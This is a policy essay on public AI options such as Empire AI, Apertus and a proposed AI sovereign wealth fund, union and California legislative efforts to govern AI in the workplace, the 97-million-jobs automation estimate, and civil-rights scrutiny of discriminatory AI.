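However, a public option holds down private companies' prices only where it has room for more customers and is good enough for what they need. A public cloud that could serve 2 percent of AI developers would save those developers money, but private clouds could go on charging the other 98 percent the same prices as before. A city that wants to summarize planning documents may be happy with a public model two years behind the best, but a company that sells coding software probably won't be.

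### What people mean by public AI

People use "public AI" for at least four arrangements, which give the public different things.

| Arrangement | What the public gets | What companies may still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Time on computers that a public body owns or rents | Chips, and sometimes the whole cloud | New York's Empire AI |
| Public data | Data that researchers and companies can use to train models | Computers and models | ERA5, a European archive of past weather |
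| Publicly built models | A model with no commercial owner | Chips | Switzerland's Apertus |
| Public shares in AI companies | Dividends and perhaps votes | The daily running of the business | Sanders's proposed fund |

Public data can help the biggest companies most, because they have the computing power to use it. Google DeepMind, for example, trained its GraphCast weather model on the public ERA5 dataset. Owning shares gives the government influence over existing companies but doesn't give their customers an alternative. Only public compute and publicly built models can be public options in the strict sense, and only if enough people can use them.

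Advocates define public AI in different ways. Sitaraman and Pascal include utility-style regulation of private companies. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, count only government efforts to develop some layer of the AI stack, which excludes regulation and open-source projects that no government backs.

A white paper from the Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that promotes the idea internationally, sets a more demanding test. A system must be available to everyone free or at cost, be under the public's ultimate control, and have lasting enough funding to stay public. The network believes that regulation can only slow companies down, whereas building public AI lets citizens choose the direction. It also hopes that public developers will work out safety practices that governments can later require of everyone.

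This test is useful because it rules out many arrangements. A company that donates computer time to universities gives them access, but it can stop next year. A wealth fund might give the public control and a lasting income without giving anyone a model to use.

### The national-security case

In 2024, Sitaraman and Pascal argued against the claim that the United States must leave its AI companies alone to beat China. They think public AI would do more for national security, because it would produce useful inventions, make the government less dependent on a few companies, serve needs that markets neglect and improve safety research.

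Independence is the most persuasive of these reasons. Their example is Elon Musk, whose Starlink satellites became important to Ukraine's defense and who acknowledged withholding service to prevent a Ukrainian attack. A government that relies on one supplier has to worry about the owner's opinions as well as the supplier's prices. It is also vulnerable to the supplier's mistakes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike shut down computers at government agencies and airlines.

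The argument from innovation is weaker. Sitaraman and Pascal write that companies facing little competition and no regulation will stop innovating. That may become true of AI, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been competing hard to release better models. Public researchers could still contribute by working on problems with no obvious buyer. Sitaraman and Pascal contrast the billions of dollars technology companies have spent choosing which videos and advertisements people see with the much smaller effort to improve veterans' benefits.

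For safety reasons, some advocates of public AI would rather have government scientists than corporate engineers be the first to handle a superintelligent system. The government could keep it in a classified facility, would face less commercial pressure to release it, and has decades of experience with nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. This addresses the profit motive, but governments also have military reasons to hurry. A military that fears China's progress might deploy a risky system that a cautious company would hold back, and secrecy would make that decision harder for outsiders to challenge.

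### Four kinds of national program

Sitaraman and Parek compare programs in nine jurisdictions and sort them into four types. In one type, outsourced provision, the government obtains AI from private companies through contracts, subsidies or donations. This is fast, but it can strengthen the dominant companies and leave officials with little knowledge of their own. India has tried to limit the first problem by using grants and competitions to develop startups.

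Networked collaboration means paying universities and research institutes to build and share resources. Canada's AI institutes work this way and also advise businesses and train researchers. The model suits research with no clear path to profit, but it needs steady funding and a lot of coordination to compete with private laboratories for staff.

State-corporate fusion relies on companies that the state owns or strongly influences, as in China. The government gets direct control over development, while the companies can recruit abroad and make deals more freely than a ministry could. This type is the least attractive to an American who distrusts concentrated power, because it combines state and corporate power, which Brandeis wanted to keep apart.

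The fourth type is the public option, which a government builds and runs alongside private services. Most countries mix the types. For example, they may outsource their cloud while building their own data sets.

### What governments have built

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give researchers the computers, data and tools they can't afford. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot a year later, before Congress had passed a law to fund the full version. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. According to Sitaraman and Parek, Amazon also contributed computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to their models. Sitaraman and Parek classify the pilot as outsourced provision.

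The pilot has supported hundreds of research projects, and in 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million for a center to run a longer-lasting version. The pilot helps researchers, but it puts no pressure on Microsoft's prices because Microsoft decides how much to give.

New York's Empire AI is closer to public ownership. It began in 2024 with more than $400 million, including up to $275 million from the state and the rest from universities and private donors. Later commitments raised the total above $500 million. Researchers at the member universities use its computers, which are at the University at Buffalo. The first machine started with 96 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 100,000 at the data center xAI opened in Memphis in 2024.

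California has not gone as far. CalCompute, a planned public cloud for researchers and startups, first appeared in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He signed a new version as part of SB 53 in September 2025. That law calls for a consortium to design the cloud, if possible within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. But this part of the law takes effect only when the legislature provides money, and SB 53 itself provided no money or hardware.

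Switzerland has the best example of a publicly built model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in more than 1,000 languages. The larger version took about 6 million chip-hours on the public supercomputer Alps, or about two months on the 4,096 Nvidia chips the team used at its peak.

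Apertus is unusually open. Along with the weights, the team published the code, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, under a license that allows commercial use. It also excluded text from websites that opted out of AI training, even if they opted out after the text was collected. The telecommunications company Swisscom offers the model to businesses, and a nonprofit service connected with the Public AI movement offers it to people elsewhere.

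Apertus performed respectably for its size. On a set of general language tests, its developers reported an average score of 67.5 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 67.3 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size and 69.8 percent for a slightly larger Qwen model from Alibaba. Those two models were about a year old at the time, and the best commercial models were well ahead of both. Training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took roughly 6.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

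### What these budgets can buy

Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in a single fiscal year, and the largest companies have raised their spending since. The NAIRR task force's $2.6 billion comes to $433 million a year, or about two days of Microsoft's planned spending. New York and its partners have committed slightly more than that to Empire AI in total.

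Sums like these can still buy a lot of computing power. At $3 per chip-hour, $433 million would buy about 144 million hours, enough to train the larger Apertus 24 times or to support thousands of smaller projects. If used to train a single model, those hours would provide nearly eight times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. That model would be substantial, but training it would leave no money for salaries, failed experiments or the computers needed to answer users' questions, and private laboratories would be training larger ones.

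At this scale, a public option can give universities the means to check companies' claims and can build models for government work or for languages that companies neglect. It can also limit what companies charge for routine tasks. It can't put competitive pressure on companies selling the most capable models, because customers who want those have no public substitute. Advocates who want that pressure have to seek either tens of billions of dollars a year in public funding or influence over the companies that already spend that much.

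### Owning half the companies

Sanders chose the second route, introducing the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. The progressive group MoveOn started a petition for it. The bill's central measure is what he calls a one-time 50 percent tax, which companies would pay in stock instead of cash. It would apply to businesses with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, according to a summary of the bill.

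The bill's text, which Bernie Sanders's Senate office published, requires companies to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold half of all equity afterward. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, because issuing only 50 would give the public a third, as the center-right think tank American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?*. An investor who owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent.

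American Action Forum reads the bill as applying to later share issues too, so that the public's stake stays at half. That would make raising money expensive. If a company sold $10 billion of stock to new investors, the matching shares for the fund would transfer about $5 billion from the existing private owners to the public. Supporters might welcome this as a way to slow the data-center boom, but it would most affect a smaller company trying to catch up with Google, which can pay for more of its growth out of profits.

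The fund would receive the same proportion of every class of stock, so a founder who controls a company through shares with extra votes would lose that control. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block most shareholder proposals but would need allies to pass its own. But shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model, so the fund's board seats would matter more. According to American Action Forum, the fund's directors would have to pursue its public goals even at the expense of profits, and shareholders could not hold them liable for doing so.

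Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than four could belong to one party. Some seats would go to representatives of labor, privacy, public safety and AI safety. A company with other businesses, such as Google's parent Alphabet, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI operations. That deadline looks unrealistic, since AT&T took nearly two years to carry out the breakup it agreed to in 1982.

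### Where the money would come from

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5 percent would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But the fund could not sell its stock. Sanders said the money would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, as Roll Call reported in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

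Because companies pay dividends on all their shares, not only the public's, they would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is more than all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2024. The early checks would probably be much smaller than $1,000.

Sanders also said the public would lose nothing in a crash, according to the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the stock. But if Congress had come to rely on the payouts for housing or health care, it would have to find the money elsewhere, probably during a recession.

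The bill also faces legal and political obstacles. The Congressional Research Service has warned of constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026). An obvious challenge would rest on the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. Companies would argue that a tax payable only in their own stock is such a taking. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

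### Smaller stakes and private funds

The general idea also has support outside the left. Trump said the public could become "a partner" in AI companies, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Moon (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had floated a 5 percent stake in each leading company. To provide that stake, a company with 100 shares would have to issue only about five more.

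In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At a valuation near $1 trillion, those shares would be worth roughly $50 billion. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* explains that the fund would be part of the company and take a legal form that requires less disclosure than a foundation. The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Anthropic was courting public favor "while still holding control".

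People who distrust the companies have reason to scrutinize these offers. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A government with 5 percent of a company would benefit from protecting it but would have too few votes to direct it. Sanders's bill is better on this point because it bans bailouts from the fund and gives the public enough votes to object.

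Public ownership does not remove the conflict of interest. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* is sympathetic to the bill but warns that the public would own "a profitable, but toxic, asset", because payments to the public would depend on companies that eliminate jobs and burn fossil fuels. A family that receives $1,000 a year from AI may be less willing to support a law that cuts the payment to $600. That reluctance would be most damaging to socialists who want to shrink the industry.

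Owning half of every competitor also weakens competition. Suppose a price cut would raise OpenAI's profit by $3 billion and reduce Anthropic's by $5 billion. OpenAI's private owners would approve, but a fund that owned half of each company would lose $1 billion. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, though American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when all the fund's directors have the same goals.

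Common ownership might appeal to people who worry about a dangerous race, because a common owner could press every laboratory to slow down at once. It is unclear whether the ban on coordination would allow this. Neo-Brandeisians and people worried about extinction could therefore want opposite amendments to the same clause.

### Can the government build it?

Skeptics of public AI think its advocates underestimate how hard the work is. Good AI researchers are scarce, and the best can earn millions of dollars a year, far more than the president's $400,000 salary. A budget dispute in Congress can interrupt work and leave expensive chips idle. Skeptics also object to comparisons with the Apollo program, since no company could make money going to the moon in the 1960s, whereas investors are eager to fund AI.

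Sitaraman and Pascal reply that public AI would supplement private investment. They add that the government has managed urgent technical projects before, from the Manhattan Project to Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the development of Covid vaccines. They see the need to hire many technical experts as a benefit, because years of outsourcing have left agencies unable to judge what they buy.

Their examples partly support the skeptics. NASA took more than 4 percent of the federal budget at Apollo's height, and Warp Speed succeeded largely by paying private drug companies. Contractors also run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest computers. Public AI would probably work best the same way, with public ownership and goals but a good deal of private labor.

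Apertus is better evidence for a modest program than for an ambitious one. Public universities, which were not trying to beat OpenAI, recruited a capable team without matching Silicon Valley's pay and produced a model that outsiders can use and inspect. The American government is well able to hire a few hundred people to run shared computers and build models for public agencies. A program that promised to overtake the private laboratories would probably fail, and its failure would discredit the modest version too.

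### Would it still depend on Nvidia?

Public AI projects mostly buy their chips from the companies whose power worries the projects' supporters. Empire AI and Apertus both run on Nvidia hardware, and if every state built its own Empire AI, Nvidia would gain 50 reliable customers. NAIRR depends on donations from the cloud companies. Sitaraman and Pascal point out that the Pentagon's shared AI platform used a private cloud and a private contractor.

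Owning a machine still leaves the public less dependent than renting one. A cloud company can raise its prices next year or give its own developers priority. Nvidia can't do either with a chip it has already sold, although the owner will need software updates and, after several years, a replacement. Public ownership is therefore a better remedy for Amazon's and Microsoft's power than for Nvidia's.

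Governments can also buy chips from companies other than Nvidia. The Energy Department's Frontier and El Capitan supercomputers use chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Large public orders could give programmers a reason to write software that runs on both companies' chips. That would help private developers as well, though both companies rely on TSMC to manufacture their best chips. Sitaraman and Pascal would address the remaining dependence with nondiscrimination rules for chip and cloud companies, so their public option adds to regulation more than it replaces it.

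### What if the government is the danger?

Many on the left now see government misuse as the most serious objection to public AI. A public system would give an administration computers, data and technical staff that it could use for surveillance or deportation. In its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic could refuse to lift its safeguards because the department had no equally good model of its own. The independence from suppliers that Sitaraman and Pascal praise would also let officials bypass a supplier that objects to abuse.

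Some advocates of public AI acknowledge that the federal government has spied on civil-rights leaders and collected Americans' data in bulk. They want strict privacy rules and independent oversight, and they argue that Congress, courts and voters can hold a public agency to account in ways they can't with a company. These safeguards would work well if the government obeys its overseers, but in March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners despite a law that allowed removal only for misconduct or neglect. The seven commissioners Sanders proposes could face similar pressure, and they would hold half the votes in the companies that control much of what people read and write.

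Defenders of public AI can reply that a hostile government doesn't need it. Such a government can buy what it wants from a willing company or threaten an unwilling one with the loss of contracts. American Action Forum notes that Trump's administration had already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies by the time Sanders introduced his bill. But a company that refuses can at least delay the government and make the dispute public. The added danger from public AI is greatest for a model with military abilities or a fund that controls private boards, and fairly small for a university computer that climate scientists use.

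The best protection against presidential control is probably to spread public AI across institutions outside the federal government. A president can't dismiss the managers of Empire AI or give orders to the University of California, though federal research grants give Washington some influence over both. Publishing a model's weights also protects the people who rely on it, because a later government that cuts off money for the next version can't take back copies of the current one.

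## Labor unions and control over AI at work

Public ownership would change who profits from AI, but an agency that owned its model could still use it to cut staff or make the remaining staff work faster. Unions care most about who decides how an employer uses AI, because they expect the technology to shift bargaining power away from workers. Workers win raises and safer conditions partly because their employer would struggle without them. An employer that can replace some of them, or monitor all of them constantly, has less reason to agree to their demands. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, an essay from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders observes that machines draw no pay, take no time off, need no health insurance and never "form a union".

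Some companies sell their products on these grounds. Sanders's staff on the Senate labor committee collected examples in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025). Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, offers customers relief from "high labor costs", and its competitor Aurora lists "no workers compensation" as an advantage of having no driver. The argument also applies to software that replaces nobody. A hotel system that reorders housekeepers' tasks throughout the day takes away their control over the pace of their work.

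### What the writers won

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Its contract binds the studios that sign it, and the union can take violations to an arbitrator.

The most important AI clause concerns pay and credit. A writer who adapts existing material usually earns less, and has a weaker claim to credit, than one who writes an original script. Without the clause, a studio could have a chatbot draft a story and then pay a writer the lower rate to "adapt" it. The contract prevents this by not counting AI output as literary or source material, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *AI Related Terms of Hollywood Writer's Strike Settlement* (2023). Under the contract, AI cannot be a "writer" because it is not a person.

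According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* (2023), a company must tell a writer if material it hands over contains AI output. This duty would be pointless if studios could never produce such material, so the Washington Examiner's *Hollywood writers gain protections from artificial intelligence replacements* (2023) overstated the deal when it reported that the studios had agreed not to use generative AI to produce scripts at all. The contract prevents studios from saving money by paying a writer less to fix an AI draft, but it offers less protection against a studio that hires no writer. It also forbids companies to require writers to use AI, though writers may choose to use it if the company consents.

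The 2023 deal did not settle whether studios could let AI developers train models on scripts. The union only reserved the right to argue that such training was illegal. The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps the earlier protections and requires studios to tell the union in writing when they license scripts, or productions based on them, to train a commercial generative AI system. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) explains that the union can then ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers. The union can't veto the license or insist on payment.

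The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the union's summary "fairly light" on AI. The union's priority in 2026 was its strained health fund, and it won a projected $321 million in additional contributions to the fund, including $280 million in new money from the companies. A union has limited leverage, and its members may reasonably prefer health insurance now to a possible share of training revenue later, but four years is a long time to leave AI terms unchanged.

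Fewer than one in ten American workers belonged to a union in 2024, so most could not win even these clauses and depend on the law instead.

### The AFL-CIO's program

The AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, set out eight principles in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The first is that labor and management should negotiate the adoption of new technology. The federation also wants employers to give advance notice of job losses, along with income support and retraining. Under its principles, employers could collect data about workers only if the workers opt in, and workers could appeal to a human being when an automated system makes decisions about pay, schedules, discipline, hiring or firing. The federation also wants public agencies to bargain with their unions before adopting AI tools that affect jobs or services.

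Perhaps the most demanding proposal is a right to override an AI decision without retaliation. A nurse who thought a hospital's software had misjudged a patient could follow her own judgment. Employers can object that the nurse will sometimes be wrong when the software is right, and that the hospital will pay for the mistake. That is a reason to review overrides afterward, but a nurse who expects punishment for every disagreement will soon stop disagreeing, and the hospital will lose her check on the software.

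Under American labor law, an employer with a duty to negotiate can still generally impose its final offer if it has bargained in good faith and reached an impasse. The AFL-CIO therefore wants stronger labor rights as well as new rules for AI.

The federation held a summit on this agenda in March 2026, described in *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (2026). It also joined the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America and other groups in a letter to Congress that appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). They asked for federal protections to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk from AI, later signed the letter.

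Most of the recent progress had come from the states, and the Trump administration was trying to block state AI laws without offering workers comparable federal protection. A company with staff in every state can still fairly complain about having to follow fifty sets of rules.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California has tried to turn part of this program into law. In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required a human to review firing and disciplinary decisions made mainly by an automated system. Employers would also have had to give workers at least 30 days' notice before using such systems, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*.

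Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. He agreed that employers could misuse the technology but objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to limits on the use of customer ratings. He also wanted to see how well forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency worked, as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. McNerney promised a new version for 2026.

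That bill, SB 947, started out narrower than SB 7 and was later narrowed further. *SB 947* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood in June. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups still opposed it, warning of "costly litigation for even the smallest of employers". Newsom signed the final version on September 30, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027.

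| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| When the employer must give notice | Before using the system | After a decision | After a decision |
| What workers can request | The last 12 months of their data | The last 12 months of their data | A description of their data |
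| What the human reviewer must do | Check the decision against personnel files and other records | Investigate independently | Corroborate the decision, possibly with the system's own data |

Under the law, an employer can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag against them.

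The review may be less thorough than this example suggests. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets reviewers use the data behind the system's output instead of supplying their own evidence, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reported that they must supply their own. The Assembly committee cites a company whose cameras penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer would catch that mistake by watching the video but might confirm it after reading only the logged events.

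Employers may also argue that a score was only one of several factors. The law does not define "primarily relies", as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. But once the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has shown that an automated system was used to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This burden of proof matters more than the civil penalty of $500 per violation, which would hardly trouble a large company, although a court can also award punitive damages.

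The law's biggest limitation is that its rules on human review and notice cover only discipline and firing. For any decision, it bans a few uses of software, such as inferring an employee's protected status or violating labor and civil-rights laws. Otherwise, employers can let software set schedules, assign tasks and determine how fast people work, and this law does not require them to explain how it does so. The review rules also exclude hiring, so rejected applicants have to rely on civil-rights law.

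The signed law's wording on union organizing is also weak. The committee describes a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index", which flags groups of workers who seem likely to organize. The committee says the June bill barred employers from using AI to predict that workers would exercise their legal rights or to punish them for it. The signed law bars an employer from using AI to "predict and take adverse action", so calculating the index may be legal until the employer acts on it.

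Unions did get something to trade, because a union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from management by algorithm. For example, a union could offer an employer a simpler review process in return for limits on automated work quotas.

Newsom signed two related bills, which the National Law Review summarizes in *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions, with an exception for safety. SB 951 applies to mass layoffs that already require 60 days' notice. If automation is a substantial cause, the notice must identify the jobs and the technology involved, and the state will publish a summary. Employers will still decide how to describe the cause, but the summaries should provide better evidence about AI layoffs than executives' predictions do.

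### Taxes and shared profits

Sanders's staff propose a "robot tax" on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers harmed by AI. The tax would affect whether replacing a worker is profitable, while contracts and review rules affect how an employer carries out the decision.

Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year and a system that does the same work costs $50,000. A $15,000 tax on the system would make the employee cheaper, while a $5,000 tax would still leave the system cheaper and would raise money for retraining. Deciding what to tax is difficult. A company that replaces ten clerks with software is easy to identify, but a new company that never hires any clerks is not, and taxing only the first would give the second an advantage. Economists also object that taxing productive equipment makes a country poorer. Supporters can answer that employers pay payroll tax on wages and not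 on machines, so a modest tax might only offset that difference.

The staff would also require large corporations to give workers at least 20 percent of their stock and let workers elect at least 45 percent of the board. Unlike Sanders's sovereign wealth fund, this would benefit each company's own employees. It would do most for people who keep their jobs at profitable companies and little for a home health aide whose employer has no profits to share. Worker directors could be outvoted, but they would hear about automation plans early enough for a union to respond.

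Another proposal is a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. If AI raised hourly output by 25 percent, a company could cut the week from 40 hours to 32 and produce as much as before with the same staff. The gain would go to workers as free time rather than lead to layoffs. This is simple to arrange where AI helps everyone about equally, but much harder where it does nearly all of one person's job and none of another's.

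### The estimate of 97 million lost jobs

The staff report's best-known claim is that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. To get this figure, the staff took 15,638 tasks from the federal government's descriptions of 774 occupations. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate whether technology could automate each task within a decade, with four possible answers: fully, partially, only with a human involved, or not at all. They gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones and combined the ratings into a score for each occupation. Then they converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation in 2023. The total was 97 million, or almost two-thirds of the jobs counted in the government's occupational survey that year.

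The weakest step is the conversion from tasks to people. The newsletter Faster, Please! objected that the staff treated tasks a machine could do in theory as workers who would lose their jobs. JPMorgan Chase, an example in the staff's own report, shows why that is a mistake. The bank expected its operations workforce to shrink by about 10 percent over five years while its business grew by more than 25 percent. It would need at least 28 percent fewer people for each unit of business, but most of that saving would go into handling more business rather than cutting jobs.

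The ratings are a chatbot's guesses about 2035. They imply that 40 percent of home health aides will be replaced, which would require cheap robots that can safely lift and wash people. The method also leaves out new jobs, the cost of the equipment, and customers who want to deal with a person. But models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so its ratings for office work may be too low.

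The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their result one potential future. Sanders was less cautious, saying he feared the number "may be an underestimate", according to Common Dreams. The exercise suggests automation could affect low-paid service jobs as well as office work. But it can't support a forecast of unemployment, and a law that depended on the figure would be easy to discredit.

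The labor argument doesn't depend on two-thirds of all jobs disappearing. The staff also cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes in American wages over four decades to the falling relative wages of workers who did routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. Those workers lost ground without job losses anywhere near two-thirds, and their experience is much closer to the loss of bargaining power that unions describe.

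### Employment in 2026

The early evidence about generative AI points to a smaller and more uneven effect than the staff's estimate. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update of research by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. A gap like this can open without any firings, simply because companies hire fewer beginners.

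Critics of this research point to other possible causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back around when ChatGPT appeared. In their original 2025 study, the three economists tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same company. That rules out a shock that affects everyone at a company equally, but not one that mainly affects its junior programmers.

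Results also depend on which jobs count as exposed. Edlich and Slok (2026) note in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, that most earlier studies measured what AI could do in theory. They instead used records of what people actually do with Anthropic's models. The two measures can differ widely for an occupation whose employers are slow to adopt AI.

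If the gap for young workers is real and AI is the cause, it affects the people unions are least able to help, because a contract mainly protects people who already have jobs. Requirements for layoff notice or human review of firings do nothing for a graduate whom nobody hires. A shorter working week or a tax on automation might help, because either could change how many people a company wants to employ. Unions could also bargain for a minimum number of apprentices or junior posts.

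### Who may train a model

Most of these measures bind the employer, whichever company made the AI. A hospital that fires a clerk on software's advice has the same duties whether it rents a model from OpenAI or downloads one for free. A union can therefore bargain hard over AI at work without deciding whether the government should license frontier models or whether developers should publish their weights. The AFL-CIO takes no position on either question in its principles. Unions also don't have to agree on how large the industry should become, and building-trades unions welcome the work of constructing data centers.

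Unions come closest to regulating AI developers through copyright. The AFL-CIO wants companies to get creative workers' explicit consent, and pay them, before training AI on their work. The Writers Guild of America West has endorsed a bill that would make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on, according to its *Know Your Rights*. The new Writers Guild contract can't impose that requirement on developers because it binds studios, so an AI company that gets scripts from somewhere else doesn't have to notify the union.

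A consent rule would directly limit only what developers can put into a model, but it could also affect who can afford to build one. Google can pay for millions of works more easily than a university can. The Swiss team behind Apertus left out websites that had opted out of AI training, which is much easier than getting explicit consent from every author. Unions that want payment for their members may therefore come into conflict with antimonopolists who want more developers. Lower fees for public and nonprofit models would reduce the conflict, but writers would earn somewhat less.

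Unions also have reason to care about what the laboratories build. The writers' strike worked because the studios needed writers. If later models can write scripts that audiences like as much, a strike will give the union little leverage when its contract expires, however good the contract's AI clauses are. A union that expects this should want a say over how frontier models are developed, as Sanders does with his proposed pause. One that expects AI to remain a tool that needs skilled people can concentrate on the workplace, even if it distrusts employers just as much.

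## Civil-rights law and discriminatory AI systems

Civil-rights groups took up AI because employers, landlords and lenders were handing decisions to programs that can reproduce old discrimination. A program that learns from a company's past hires may favor traits those people shared, and if most of them were white men, some of those traits will have little to do with the work. Secrecy hides the pattern, since each applicant sees only their own rejection and only the employer and its software supplier can compare thousands.

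In 2014 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of national advocacy groups, joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others in publishing principles for "big data" that called for fairness in automated decisions. These groups' distrust differs from Brandeis's because it has little to do with company size. A landlord with twelve apartments can discriminate by using a cheap screening program, and breaking up large companies such as Amazon would not prevent that.

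### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the movement's founding study, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two collections of faces that researchers used to test such programs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other, so a program could do badly on darker-skinned people and still get a good score.

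Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by gender and by a skin-type scale that dermatologists use. IBM's program misclassified 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women and 0.3 percent of the lighter-skinned men. This gap was not visible in its overall error rate of 12.1 percent.

Publicity quickly led the companies to improve their systems. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test within about a year, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 percent to 1.5 percent, and IBM's had halved. The original error rates therefore don't describe today's systems, and the test measured how well systems guessed gender from a photograph, not how they made hiring decisions. The original study mattered because it showed that outsiders could find a failure that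 the companies had missed or kept quiet about.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths test

A practice has a disparate impact when it applies the same rule to everyone but disadvantages a protected group, such as women or Black applicants, more than others. The Supreme Court recognized the idea in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. Someone who brings such a claim doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, which is useful when software screened the applicants.

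Federal guidelines from 1978 include a quick check called the four-fifths test. An investigator divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and treats a result below 0.8 as a warning. If an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another, the ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, and the employer fails the test.

The test is only a rule of thumb. An employer that selects three of five people in one group and two of five in another gets the same 0.67, though one different decision would erase the gap. With large numbers, the test can miss a gap that matters. If a program advances 50 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, the ratio is 0.9, which passes. But if the second group has 100,000 applicants, 5,000 fewer of them advance than would at the first group's rate. Courts therefore also ask whether a gap is too large to be due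 to chance.

An employer can defend a disparity by showing that the requirement behind it is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can answer that a less discriminatory method would work as well. A fire department can probably defend a test of whether recruits can carry a hose, even if fewer women pass. It would have more trouble defending software that marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which often come from illness or caring for children.

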